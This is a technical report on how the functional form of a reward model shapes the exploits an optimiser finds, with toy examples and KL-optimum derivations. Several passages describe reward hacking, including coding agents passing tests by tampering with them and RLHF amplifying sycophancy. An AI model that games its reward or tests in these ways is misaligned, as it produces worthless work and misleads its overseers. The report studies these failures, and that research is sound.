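# How the Functional Form of a Reward Model Shapes the Exploits an Optimiser Finds

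## Reward models, optimisers and the four shapes compared

A reward model is a function that gives a numerical score to an AI system's output or behaviour. Developers improve the system with an optimiser, which changes the system's behaviour or picks among its outputs to raise the score. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the term broadly enough to cover both neural networks that learn from human judgements and rules that a programmer writes by hand. The broad definition is useful because a pass/fail test and a network with billions of parameters can both provide the scores in a training run.

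The score is only a proxy for the true reward, which is what the designers want but is usually too difficult to measure or write down. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difficulty with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. Ideally, its owners would base its reward on the verdict of someone who had spent hours inspecting the office. Nobody can do that for every training example, so they use a simpler signal, such as whether the robot's camera shows any mess, and a robot that closes its eyes then gets full reward. Bleach use fails as a measure for a different reason. It ordinarily rises with the amount of cleaning done, but once it becomes the target, pouring bleach down the drain earns as much reward as mopping.

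Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that fail to raise, or that lower, the true reward. An exploit is a behaviour that earns more proxy reward than its true reward justifies. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, trace such exploits to compression. A scoring function maps many behaviours to the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may score the same. The function's shape partly determines which behaviours share a score and how the score changes from one behaviour to the next. The exploits may therefore differ between step functions, straight lines, the curved surfaces of neural networks, and combined scores from several models.

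### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so learned reward models usually start from pairwise preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of such judgements. A user asked who the South African president is. One language model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The user preferred the second answer, and the comparison records that choice but not how much better the answer was.

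The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting means finding the function r that makes the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is equivalent to minimising a loss, the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. Lambert (2025) describes the standard construction in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers attach a small linear layer, or head, to a pretrained language model to turn its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. They then train the whole model on this loss, usually for one pass through the data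 to avoid overfitting.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, and a reward of 7 has no meaning by itself. The loss also contains no term for answers outside the dataset, so their scores depend on the shape of the function the designer chose to fit.

To study what goes wrong, experimenters need a true reward they can measure throughout training, and human judgements are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with it, held out a tenth for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. As they optimised harder against a proxy, its score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell.

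Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of either the logarithm of the number of comparisons or the distance the system may move from its starting point, whichever is smaller. By that formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit set by the data by only about 40%. However, a gold model is itself a neural network, so it may be easier for a neural proxy to imitate than people are.

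### Four ways of optimising against a score

The policy is the system under training, and it can be treated as a probability distribution over outputs or actions. The simplest optimiser, best-of-n, does not change the policy. It draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues use the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to measure how far this selection shifts the output distribution. For best-of-n they calculate it as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for 1,000 samples and about 10 for 60,000. Because it grows so slowly, best-of-n stays near the starting policy and can select a bizarre answer only if the policy already produces one occasionally.

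Policy-gradient training changes the policy itself. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. The cycle then repeats with the altered policy, so that small changes accumulate. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm of this type. Developers commonly add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

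maximise: expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

A larger β holds the policy closer to its starting point, where the reward model is presumably more reliable. In Gao and colleagues' runs, however, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, whatever the value of β, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. They note that this result could be sensitive to the training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n, so equal KL divergence does not guarantee equal optimisation.

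Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, introduced a cheaper relative of PPO, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). PPO needs a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, and GRPO replaces that network with a comparison inside a group. For each question the policy writes G answers (64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments), and the reward model gives them scores R₁ to R_G. The advantage of answer i, the number that decides how strongly training reinforces or discourages it, is

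Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G)) / std(R₁, …, R_G),

where std is the standard deviation. Take four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the first answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Rewards of 100, 0, 0 and 0 would produce exactly the same advantages. GRPO therefore discards the scale of the rewards within a group and keeps their relative spacing. If every answer in the group has the same reward, all the advantages are zero and, as *RePO* (2025) points out, the optimisation signal weakens.

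Planning assumes more knowledge, because the planner needs a model of the environment and a reward function that it can evaluate at will. It predicts the outcome of each candidate plan, computes the reward for that outcome, and chooses the plan with the highest reward. Amodei and colleagues considered this kind of lookahead as a defence, since designers could penalise a plan to tamper with the reward before the agent carried it out. However, planning can also be the most thorough of the four ways to search for exploits, because it can select an outcome that no existing policy has produced.

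### What functional form is, and what it is not

The functional form of a reward model is the shape of the score as a function of its input: where it is flat, where it jumps, how it slopes, and whether it has a ceiling or a floor. (Gao and colleagues use the same phrase for the equation linking gold score to KL divergence, which describes a whole training run.)

A reward model's shape can only be described relative to a stated input. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes that many modern reward models are linear layers on top of pretrained language models. Such a reward model is linear in the network's final internal state, which for the language model LLaMA 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. It is far from linear in the words of the answer or in the answer's length. The second, more complicated shape is the relevant one for an optimiser that works by changing text, so the label "neural" fits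 these models better than "linear".

Form is easy to confuse with the choice of features, meaning the properties of an output that reach the reward model at all. Two examples from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, pull them apart. In one, a household robot earns a true reward of 1 for each of three rooms that it cleans, but the proxy pays only for the attic. The proxy then ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, which is worth twice as much. Both rewards are linear sums, and the trouble comes from the missing rooms. The other example keeps the feature and alters the shape. An agent moves along a line where the true reward is a smooth bell curve over position and the proxy is a step function over the same positions. From one starting position, a coin-flip between two other places beats staying put under the bell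 curve and loses to it under the step function. (A proxy that permits no such reversal is, in their term, unhackable.)

A reward model's accuracy on held-out data doesn't determine how quickly a policy improves when trained on it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define accuracy as the share of output pairs that the reward model ranks in the same order as the true reward. This measure ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If a designer squeezes all the scores together but preserves their order, accuracy stays the same and best-of-n still picks the same answers, but policy-gradient training may become very slow. Razin and colleagues proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can raise the true reward far more slowly than a very inaccurate one if the accurate model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs that the policy is likely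 to produce. This comparison assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every output, but their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agree with it.

Held-out accuracy also measures a reward model only near its training data, since test pairs tend to come from the same source as the training pairs. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that reward models that perform alike on their training distribution can give sharply different scores once the policy has moved away from it.

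### The four shapes

A piecewise-constant reward takes a finite set of values and is flat between its jumps. Decision trees and pass/fail tests have this shape. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, learned from rules of this type, which Wu describes as covering accuracy and format. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out a version for GRPO in which the reward is 1 if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so a long derivation with a wrong answer because of a slip in its last line gets the same reward as gibberish.

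A linear reward is a weighted sum of features. OpenAI used one in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024). A language model estimated the probability that a reply had each of several features, such as a short apology or judgemental language. Each probability was multiplied by a learned weight, and the results were added up. The number of features ranged from 18 to 23, depending on whether the right response was to comply or to refuse. This sum was then added to the score of an ordinary neural reward model for helpfulness, so only the safety part of the total is linear. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company had used the method since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a successor, safe-completion training.

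Smooth neural rewards come from the Bradley-Terry procedure above. Wu gives Skywork-Reward as one example, which was trained on several human-labelled preference datasets. "Smooth" means that a small change in the network's internal representation makes a small change in the score. But text changes a word at a time, and swapping one word can still change the score a lot.

An ensemble combines several reward models into one score. In 2022, Gleave and Irving built one from language reward models by bootstrapping, which fits each member to a different random resample of the data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* cites their finding that choosing new training examples by the members' disagreement worked no better than choosing at random. For K members with scores r₁ to r_K, *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) uses the mean as the reward to maximise and the standard deviation across members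 to measure disagreement. Amodei and colleagues had earlier suggested using the minimum or a quantile instead of the mean. Running many large models takes a lot of compute, so some designers share one network among several linear heads, as *UMM-RM* (2025) describes.

An ensemble's shape depends on its members and the rule that combines them. The mean of several straight lines is another straight line, while their minimum is a line that can bend only downwards at its kinks. The mean of five pass/fail tests is a staircase with up to six levels.

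| Shape | Flat regions | Jumps | Limits on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piecewise-constant | Everywhere between thresholds | At each threshold | Highest and lowest values fixed in advance |
| Linear | Only along features with zero weight | None | None, unless the features have limits |
| Smooth neural | Wherever fitting happens to leave them | None in the internal representation | Usually a by-product of fitting |
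| Ensemble | Depend on members and combining rule | Only if a member jumps | Depend on members and combining rule |

### A toy example

A small example, invented for this report, compares the four shapes on the same problem. Suppose that an answer's true quality depends only on its length x, which ranges from 0 to 10, and equals 6x − x². Quality peaks at 9 when x = 3, returns to 0 at x = 6, and falls to −40 at x = 10. The training data cover only x = 0, 1 and 2, and give their exact qualities of 0, 5 and 8. This gives the designer more information than pairwise comparisons would.

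Within the data, quality rises with length, first by 5 and then by 3. Three points determine a parabola, so a designer who happened to fit one would recover the true quality exactly. The data are therefore enough to locate the best length if the designer also assumes the right shape. Held-out accuracy does not show whether that assumption is wrong, because any reward model whose score rises from x = 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 ranks all three pairs correctly, whatever its score at x = 10.

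Every reward model in the example is fitted to the same three points on the same single feature, so only the shape and the search method vary. A planner can evaluate the score at every length up to 10. Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the starting policy writes. If one answer in 10,000 has a length near 10, a draw of 100 answers includes such an answer about 1% of the time. Because the example has only one input, it cannot show what happens to a neglected feature, and it is a limited guide to inputs with thousands of dimensions, where much of the trouble with neural rewards arises. It does allow a direct comparison of where each shape leads the optimiser.

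## What optimisation theory says about the shape of an objective

### Selection favours errors

An optimiser that picks the option with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. If a reward model scores ten equally good answers, each with a random error, the optimiser picks the answer whose error is most in its favour. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the recommended project is worth less than its estimate on average.

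The size of the effect is easy to calculate when the errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, with cumulative distribution F and density f. The largest of n errors lies below y only if all n do, which has probability F(y)ⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, n f(y) F(y)ⁿ⁻¹, and integrating y against that density gives its mean. The online reference *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists means of 0.56 for n = 2, 1.54 for n = 10 and 2.51 for n = 100, and Max Grossmann obtains 3.24 for n = 1,000. These means are in standard deviations of the error, so if the standard deviation is half a point, the top-scoring of 100 equally good answers scores about 1.25 points too high on average. The mean grows slowly with n. It never exceeds √(2 ln n) and is only about 6.4 for ten billion draws.

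A more general proof needs neither normal nor independent errors. Let w be the option with the highest score and b the option with the highest true value. Then

score(w) − value(w) ≥ score(w) − value(b) ≥ score(b) − value(b).

The first step holds because no option has a higher true value than b, and the second because no option has a higher score than w. If the scores are unbiased, b's error averages zero, so the winner's error averages zero or more. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) sets out the argument in this form.

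The optimizer's curse is worst when the options have equal true values. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options whose true values were a distance Δ apart. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives the winner's expected error as 0.85 when Δ = 0, 0.54 when Δ is one standard deviation of the error and 0.21 when it is two. (The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 for the last two because of a mistake in the simulation, so the curse fades more slowly than it reported.) *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) similarly proves that when models compete on accumulated scores, differences in true quality can only reduce the selection bias. The curse should therefore be worst among answers of nearly equal quality, such as the better attempts of an already capable policy.

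Errors that all the options share do less harm. Suppose two equally good options are each as likely to score one point too high as one point too low. If their errors are independent, the winner's score is too high 75% of the time. If their errors always match, the winner's score is too high only half the time, and its average error is zero. A reward model that overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount therefore does not change which answer is chosen.

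Real reward models show the effect too. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed and fine-tuned each one five times, producing 25 reward models per task. They used one reward model to pick the best of up to 64 outputs, then scored its picks with the others. The model used for picking gave the highest scores. Models from a different pretraining run gave much lower scores, and the gap remained with larger models. The other reward models also make errors, so this experiment measures disagreement and only indirectly measures error.

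### When disappointment becomes harm

The highest-scoring option can be worse than its score implies and still be better than an average option. Suppose that true quality and scoring error are independent standard normal variables, and that the score is their sum, with a standard deviation of √2. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is expected to be 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of about 3.55. On average, half of that is quality and half is error, so the answer is 1.77 points worse than its score implies but 1.77 points better than a random answer. Both figures keep rising with the number of answers. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to shrink each estimate towards a prior expectation, in this case by halving it, so that the chosen answer is no longer overestimated on average. Ben-Haim points out that the designer then has to find the right probability distributions.

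The true reward falls only if the highest scores go to outputs that are actually worse, though errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution can also cancel the gains from selection. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) analyses how the true reward changes by assigning every output a proxy quantile u, the share of the starting policy's outputs that score no higher. Under best-of-n, u has density n uⁿ⁻¹, as derived earlier. The paper distinguishes four cases: as n grows, the true reward may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

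As an example of the second course, let the true reward at proxy quantile u be u − u¹⁰⁰, which rises almost in step with the proxy up to about the 95th percentile and then drops to zero at the top. Its expected value under best-of-n is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 100), which is 0.49 for a single draw, 0.82 for n = 10, 0.49 again for n = 100 and 0.09 for n = 1,000. The proxy is reliable for about 95% of outputs, but as n grows, the optimiser picks more often from the remaining 5%.

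### Rankings and gaps

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. Suppose that no two outputs have the same score. Output y wins when all n draws score no higher than y but not all of them score lower, so

P(y wins) = P(score ≤ r(y))ⁿ − P(score < r(y))ⁿ,

where the probabilities on the right refer to one draw from the starting policy. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, derive an equivalent formula and note that the sizes of the scores do not enter it. A designer could replace every score r by r³ or eʳ, or apply any other strictly increasing transformation, and best-of-n would make the same choices. A planner that maximises the score exactly over a list of known outcomes is equally indifferent. Replacing scores with pass or fail is different, because it creates ties that were not there before.

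Training with a KL penalty does depend on the sizes of the gaps. Write π₀ for the starting policy. The objective is to choose a policy π that maximises the expected reward minus β KL(π ‖ π₀). Define a candidate solution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this for r turns the whole objective into

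β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives the result from the same property of KL divergence and relates it to the Boltzmann distribution of statistical physics. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reaches the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier. Dymetman also requires Z to be finite, which depends on the reward's shape. A ceiling on the reward guarantees that Z is finite, but if the reward grows without limit, the problem may have no optimum.

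Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another shows the role of the gaps:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π₀(a)/π₀(b) × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β).

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the resulting policy, and doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Nonlinear increasing transformations stretch some gaps between scores more than others, and so lead to a different policy. Suppose the starting policy writes an ordinary answer 90% of the time, a good one 9% of the time and an exploit 1% of the time. The reward model scores the exploit highest and the ordinary answer lowest. The table compares two sets of scores with this ranking.

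| Answer | Starting policy | Best-of-10, either set | KL optimum, scores 0, 1, 2 | KL optimum, scores 0, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 34.9% | 73.9% | 0.4% |
| Good | 9% | 55.6% | 20.1% | 0.1% |
| Exploit | 1% | 9.6% | 6.1% | 99.5% |

With β = 1, raising the exploit's score from 2 to 10 changes it from a rare answer to nearly the only one, but has no effect on best-of-10.

Large reward gaps can even make training increase a behaviour that it would otherwise reduce. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that the KL optimum makes replies endorsing a user's false belief more common exactly when those replies have a higher average weight exp(r/β) than honest ones. They warn that a few very high scores can dominate this average. Suppose every honest reply scores 1, while 99% of sycophantic replies score 0 and the rest score 10. The sycophantic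 replies have a lower average score, at 0.1. With β = 10, their average weight is 1.02, against 1.11 for honest replies, so training makes sycophancy rarer. With β = 1, their average weight is 221, against 2.7 for honest replies, so training makes sycophancy more common.

### What a correct ranking guarantees

If the proxy ranks every output correctly, the optimum cannot be worse than the starting policy, even if the proxy distorts the gaps between rewards. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves this for KL-regularised training, and it also follows from a formula by Shapira and colleagues. The change in the average true reward equals its covariance, under the starting policy, with exp(r/β), divided by Z. If r rises whenever the true reward rises, so does exp(r/β), so its covariance with the true reward cannot be negative. The same argument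 applies at each successive value of β, so the average true reward never falls as the penalty loosens. In this idealised setting, the true reward can rise and then fall, as Gao and colleagues observed, only if the proxy ranks some outputs in the wrong order.

The guarantee only compares the starting policy with the exact optimum, whereas Skalse and colleagues' definition of an unhackable proxy covers every pair of policies under consideration. It also treats each prompt separately, but in practice one network answers all the prompts, and exaggerated gaps on some may draw its limited capacity away from the rest.

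In tasks with several steps, transforming the rewards can change the optimal policy even if it preserves their order, because the agent maximises their sum. Suppose one route earns rewards of 2 and 2, and another earns 3 and 0. The first has the larger total, 4 against 3. Squaring each reward preserves the order of the individual rewards but makes the totals 8 and 9, so the second route becomes optimal. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) catalogues transformations that preserve the optimal policies in such tasks. One is potential shaping, which adds a bonus for moving to a state with a higher "potential" and takes it back when the agent leaves. Potential shaping can change the order of the individual rewards without changing which policy is best.

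Designers can choose how much the gaps between rewards matter. *InfAlign* (2024) replaces each reward with its quantile under the starting policy, which no strictly increasing transformation of the rewards can change. Amini and colleagues achieve the same effect by training a policy to imitate best-of-n. When they trained a model to write positive film reviews, their method produced half of the points on the best available trade-off between reward and KL divergence, while PPO produced 4% in one comparison and a third in the other. Soft best-of-n, which Khalaf and colleagues use to limit reward hacking, draws n outputs and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λr), where r is the reward. A very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n and λ = 0 gives a random pick, but intermediate values make the choice sensitive to the gaps.

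GRPO falls in between, since its advantages depend only on the relative spacing of rewards within a group. Four answers with rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 have advantages of +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the top reward becomes 100, the ranking stays the same, but the second-best answer's advantage drops from +0.45 to −0.55, so training discourages an answer it would otherwise have reinforced.

### Curvature and gambling

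When an action's outcome is uncertain, the curvature of the reward determines whether taking risks increases the expected reward. Suppose an exam has a pass mark of 60, and the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. A safe approach always scores 30 and never passes. A gamble that scores 0 or 60 with equal probability has the same average score but passes half the time. If scores cannot be negative, no gamble with an average of 30 can pass more often, because a pass rate above one half would push the average above 30.

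In general, an agent that can choose any gamble with a given average obtains the concave envelope of the reward, the lowest concave curve that nowhere lies below it. For an average score x and a reward function v, its height is

the largest value of (1 − p) v(w) + p v(z), subject to (1 − p) w + p z = x.

Here the agent lands on w with probability 1 − p and on z with probability p. For the exam, the envelope rises in a straight line from a reward of 0 at score 0 to a reward of 1 at score 60, then stays flat. An agent gains from gambling wherever the envelope is above the reward.

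The shape of the reward also determines which gamble is best. Under a linear reward, a safe 30 and a fair coin flip between 0 and 60 have the same expected value. A square-root reward favours the safe choice, 5.5 against 3.9. If the reward is the square of the score, the safe choice gives 900, the coin flip an expected 1,800, and a 30% chance of scoring 100 (otherwise 0) an expected 3,000. A convex reward therefore pushes the agent towards the most extreme outcome available, while a pass mark of 60 gives it no reason to aim higher. Squaring keeps non-negative scores in the same order, so this is another case where a change to the reward preserves the ranking of outcomes but changes the optimal choice.

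A fair gamble leaves the average score unchanged, but the agent will also accept gambles that lower it. It will choose a 10% chance of 60 and a 90% chance of 0, which averages only 6, over a certain 30, because 30 is below the pass mark. The risk is greater when scores have no lower limit. If a failure can score −1,000, a gamble with an average of 30 can pass 97% of the time and end in disaster the other 3%. The agent ignores the size of that loss because the pass/fail reward is the same for a disaster as for a near miss.

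*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) studies how an employer should respond to this behaviour. In its model, a worker chooses how much effort to make and privately sees a provisional output. The worker can then add any random noise that leaves the average output unchanged, and the employer pays according to the final result. The paper proves that the employer loses nothing by making the worker's utility concave in output. Under any contract, the worker can gamble up to the contract's concave envelope, so an employer who does not enjoy risk may as well offer that envelope directly, which removes the worker's reason to gamble.

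If the worker is also indifferent to risk and has a limited ability to pay the employer back, a linear contract is optimal. If the worker could not gamble, the employer would prefer a convex contract, which motivates effort cheaply by concentrating pay on the highest outputs. Because the worker can gamble, the contract has to be concave, and a linear contract is the closest a concave contract can get to convex.

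These conclusions depend on gambling being free and unrestricted. When Barron and colleagues add a cost that rises with the variance of the gamble, the best contract becomes convex again, though never convex enough to make gambling worthwhile. Palomino and Prat (2002), in *Risk Taking and Optimal Contracts for Money Managers*, model a manager who controls the riskiness of a portfolio and find that a fixed bonus for beating a threshold is optimal under general conditions. Barron and colleagues say their approach differs in the range of gambles allowed. They allow any noise with the right average, whereas Palomino and Prat restrict the manager to a specified family of distributions.

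Only part of this applies to reward models. The argument that a linear contract saves money does not, because the designer of an AI system pays nothing to give reward. The concave envelope does apply, because it follows from the agent's choices alone. It matters when the policy can choose how risky an action is but not how it turns out, as with a trade or a program that might crash. The policy gains nothing by choosing at random between two answers with known scores, since it could give the better one every time.

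### Slopes and samples

An optimiser also has to find high scores, and methods differ in the information they use to do so. The most direct gradient method computes the slope of the reward with respect to the input and moves the input uphill. The slope of a pass/fail reward is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist, so this method has no direction to follow. If the reward comes from a smooth neural model, the method can climb for many steps and reach inputs that the starting policy would almost never produce.

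Policy-gradient training needs no slope in the reward itself. If θ stands for the policy's parameters, the gradient of the expected reward is

∇ Σ π(y) r(y) = Σ r(y) ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y),

where ∇ means differentiation with respect to θ. Only π is differentiated. The reward appears as a plain number attached to each sampled output, so a step function will do as long as some samples land on each side of the step.

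With the same pass mark of 60, a policy whose scores are normally distributed with mean 30 and standard deviation 10 passes 0.13% of the time, and raising the mean by a point adds only about 0.04 percentage points. With a standard deviation of 30, the pass rate is 16% and an extra point adds 0.8 percentage points, about 18 times as much. A policy that varies more therefore gets a stronger signal from the same pass mark. Razin and colleagues make the general point that the same reward model can give widely varying rewards to one language model's outputs and nearly equal rewards to another's.

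In the first of these cases, gradient ascent also pushes the policy to take more risk. When the policy can adjust its standard deviation as well as its mean, the slope for the standard deviation is (60 − mean)/(standard deviation) times the slope for the mean. That ratio is three here, so gradient ascent initially widens the spread three times as fast as it raises the mean. Once the mean passes 60, the ratio becomes negative and training narrows the spread.

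Sampling methods can succeed where the gradient signal is weak. A GRPO group of 64 answers from the narrower policy has only an 8% chance of containing a pass, and a group without one produces no learning signal. Best-of-1,000 needs only one pass to succeed and has a 74% chance of finding one.

Narrow peaks reverse the comparison, because best-of-n can multiply the probability of any output by at most n. Best-of-1,000 therefore returns a one-in-a-million exploit at most 0.1% of the time, however high its score. The KL optimum has no such limit. If every other answer has the same score and the exploit scores 20β higher, the KL optimum multiplies the exploit's odds by e²⁰, about 485 million, so the exploit makes up 99.8% of the optimal policy's output. Whether training reaches that policy depends on the reward surface around the exploit. When similar but less extreme answers also score above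 average, training can make each more common in turn until the exploit itself is no longer rare. If the exploit is an isolated peak on an otherwise flat surface, neither kind of gradient method gets any information about it until a sample lands there.

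## Piecewise-constant rewards: exploiting the threshold

### Trees, tests and rubrics

A piecewise-constant reward divides the possible inputs into cells that do not overlap and gives each cell one value. If the cells are C₁ to C_m and their values are v₁ to v_m, then

r(x) = v_j whenever x lies in C_j.

A piecewise-constant reward is the same for every input in a cell, so an optimiser can gain only by moving to a cell with a higher value. Decision trees, pass/fail tests and rubrics produce rewards of this form.

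A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes/no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold, until it reaches a leaf with a fixed reward. Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, proposed learning such trees from preferences. Because each test uses a single feature, the leaves divide the input space into boxes with sides parallel to the axes. With one number for the state and one for the action, for example, two tests cut the plane into three rectangles. Bewley and Lecue write the reward as a weighted sum of 0/1 indicators, one for each leaf, so it is linear in those indicators but a step function of the original features.

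A pass/fail test has only two cells, but the boundary between them can be complicated. In a coding task, the passing cell contains every program that gives the expected outputs on the tested inputs, whatever it does on other inputs. If programs can affect the test itself, the passing cell also contains programs that pass by doing so.

A rubric is a list of criteria, and a judge, usually a language model, marks each one as met or not met. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) writes the reward as

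R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K),

where s_k is 1 if the judge accepts that the answer meets criterion k and 0 otherwise, and w_k is that criterion's weight. Ten equally weighted criteria allow 1,024 combinations of verdicts but only 11 different rewards. A rubric gives credit for partial progress where a single test would give none, but each criterion adds another threshold to exploit.

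### Stopping at the line and crossing it another way

Suppose students need 60 marks to pass an exam. One works honestly and stops after reaching 60. Another obtains the answer sheet and scores 100. Both pass, but the examiner would need a different remedy for each. Raising the pass mark to 80 makes the first student do more work but has no effect on the second.

When an optimiser stops just past the threshold, the designer loses only the quality that further effort would have added, and loses nothing if the threshold is where they want it. An optimiser that crosses the threshold by an unintended route can produce worthless work, because the passing cell contains behaviour that the designer meant to exclude. Protecting the answer sheet better would help prevent this, as would a test that the answer sheet cannot satisfy.

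Honest mistakes make both exploits harder to measure. A program whose author misunderstood the task may still pass an incomplete test suite. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates such false positives from cases where a coding agent passes through an illegitimate process. *Countdown-Code* (2026) similarly uses a monitor to look for signs of cheating, since a solution that passes the visible tests and fails hidden ones is not proof of reward hacking. It reports confirmed cheats as a share of all solutions that pass the visible tests. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) defines an exploit more broadly, as any patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix. Rates from these studies are therefore not directly comparable.

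### The edge in the toy example

The training data in the toy example give qualities of 0, 5 and 8 at lengths of 0, 1 and 2. A tree with three leaves can fit them exactly. If the designer places each threshold halfway between neighbouring data points, the tree splits at 0.5 and 1.5, so every length from 1.5 upwards gets a reward of 8.

Now suppose that each unit of length carries a small penalty c, perhaps because longer answers use more compute. Within the top leaf the optimiser's total is 8 − cx, which is highest at the leaf's lower edge, x = 1.5. True quality there is 6 × 1.5 − 1.5² = 6.75, although the reward is 8 and a length of 3 would have a quality of 9. Even a penalty of a thousandth of a point per unit is enough to move the optimiser to this edge, because the reward is constant within the leaf. If the penalty is between 3 and 10 per unit, it outweighs the 3 extra points for reaching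 the top leaf, so the optimiser stops at 0.5, where true quality is only 2.75. With no penalty, lengths of 1.5 and 10 score the same, so other influences determine which one the optimiser chooses.

An edge placed anywhere between 1 and 2 fits the three training points equally well, so the true quality at the stopping point could be anything from just above 5 to 8. The rule for placing thresholds therefore determines how much quality is lost to the exploit.

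Imprecise control makes the exploit less harmful. Suppose the policy chooses a target length but the actual length has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and each unit of length costs 0.1. A target of exactly 1.5 would miss the top leaf half the time and lose 3 points each time. The best target balances the extra chance of reaching the leaf against the cost of length:

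3 f(z) / 0.1 = 0.1, where z = (target − 1.5) / 0.1

and f is the standard normal density. The solution is z = 3.09, which gives a target of 1.81 and a miss about once in 1,000 attempts. Average true quality rises to 7.57. The policy keeps a margin solely to protect its reward, but in this case the margin also improves the answer.

### Reward trees for flying a jet

In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) tried reward trees on a more demanding problem, controlling a simulated jet. The motive, according to Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2023) in *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, is that experts can recognise good flying but cannot always explain what makes it good. The experiments used formulas, called oracles, in place of pilots. Each oracle compared pairs of flights to provide training data and supplied the true reward for measuring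 the results.

The agent's jet had to manoeuvre in relation to a second, reference jet in three tasks:

- In Follow, the agent turns to fly in formation with a jet on a straight path. The true reward is a linear function of distance, closing speed and the angle between the two jets' upward directions.
- In Chase, the agent pursues a jet that turns at random. At each timestep, the true reward is −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll), minus a further 100 if the altitude is below 50.
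- In Land, the agent approaches a runway. The true reward has 15 terms, four of them step-shaped penalties, including 10 points for touching the ground before the runway.

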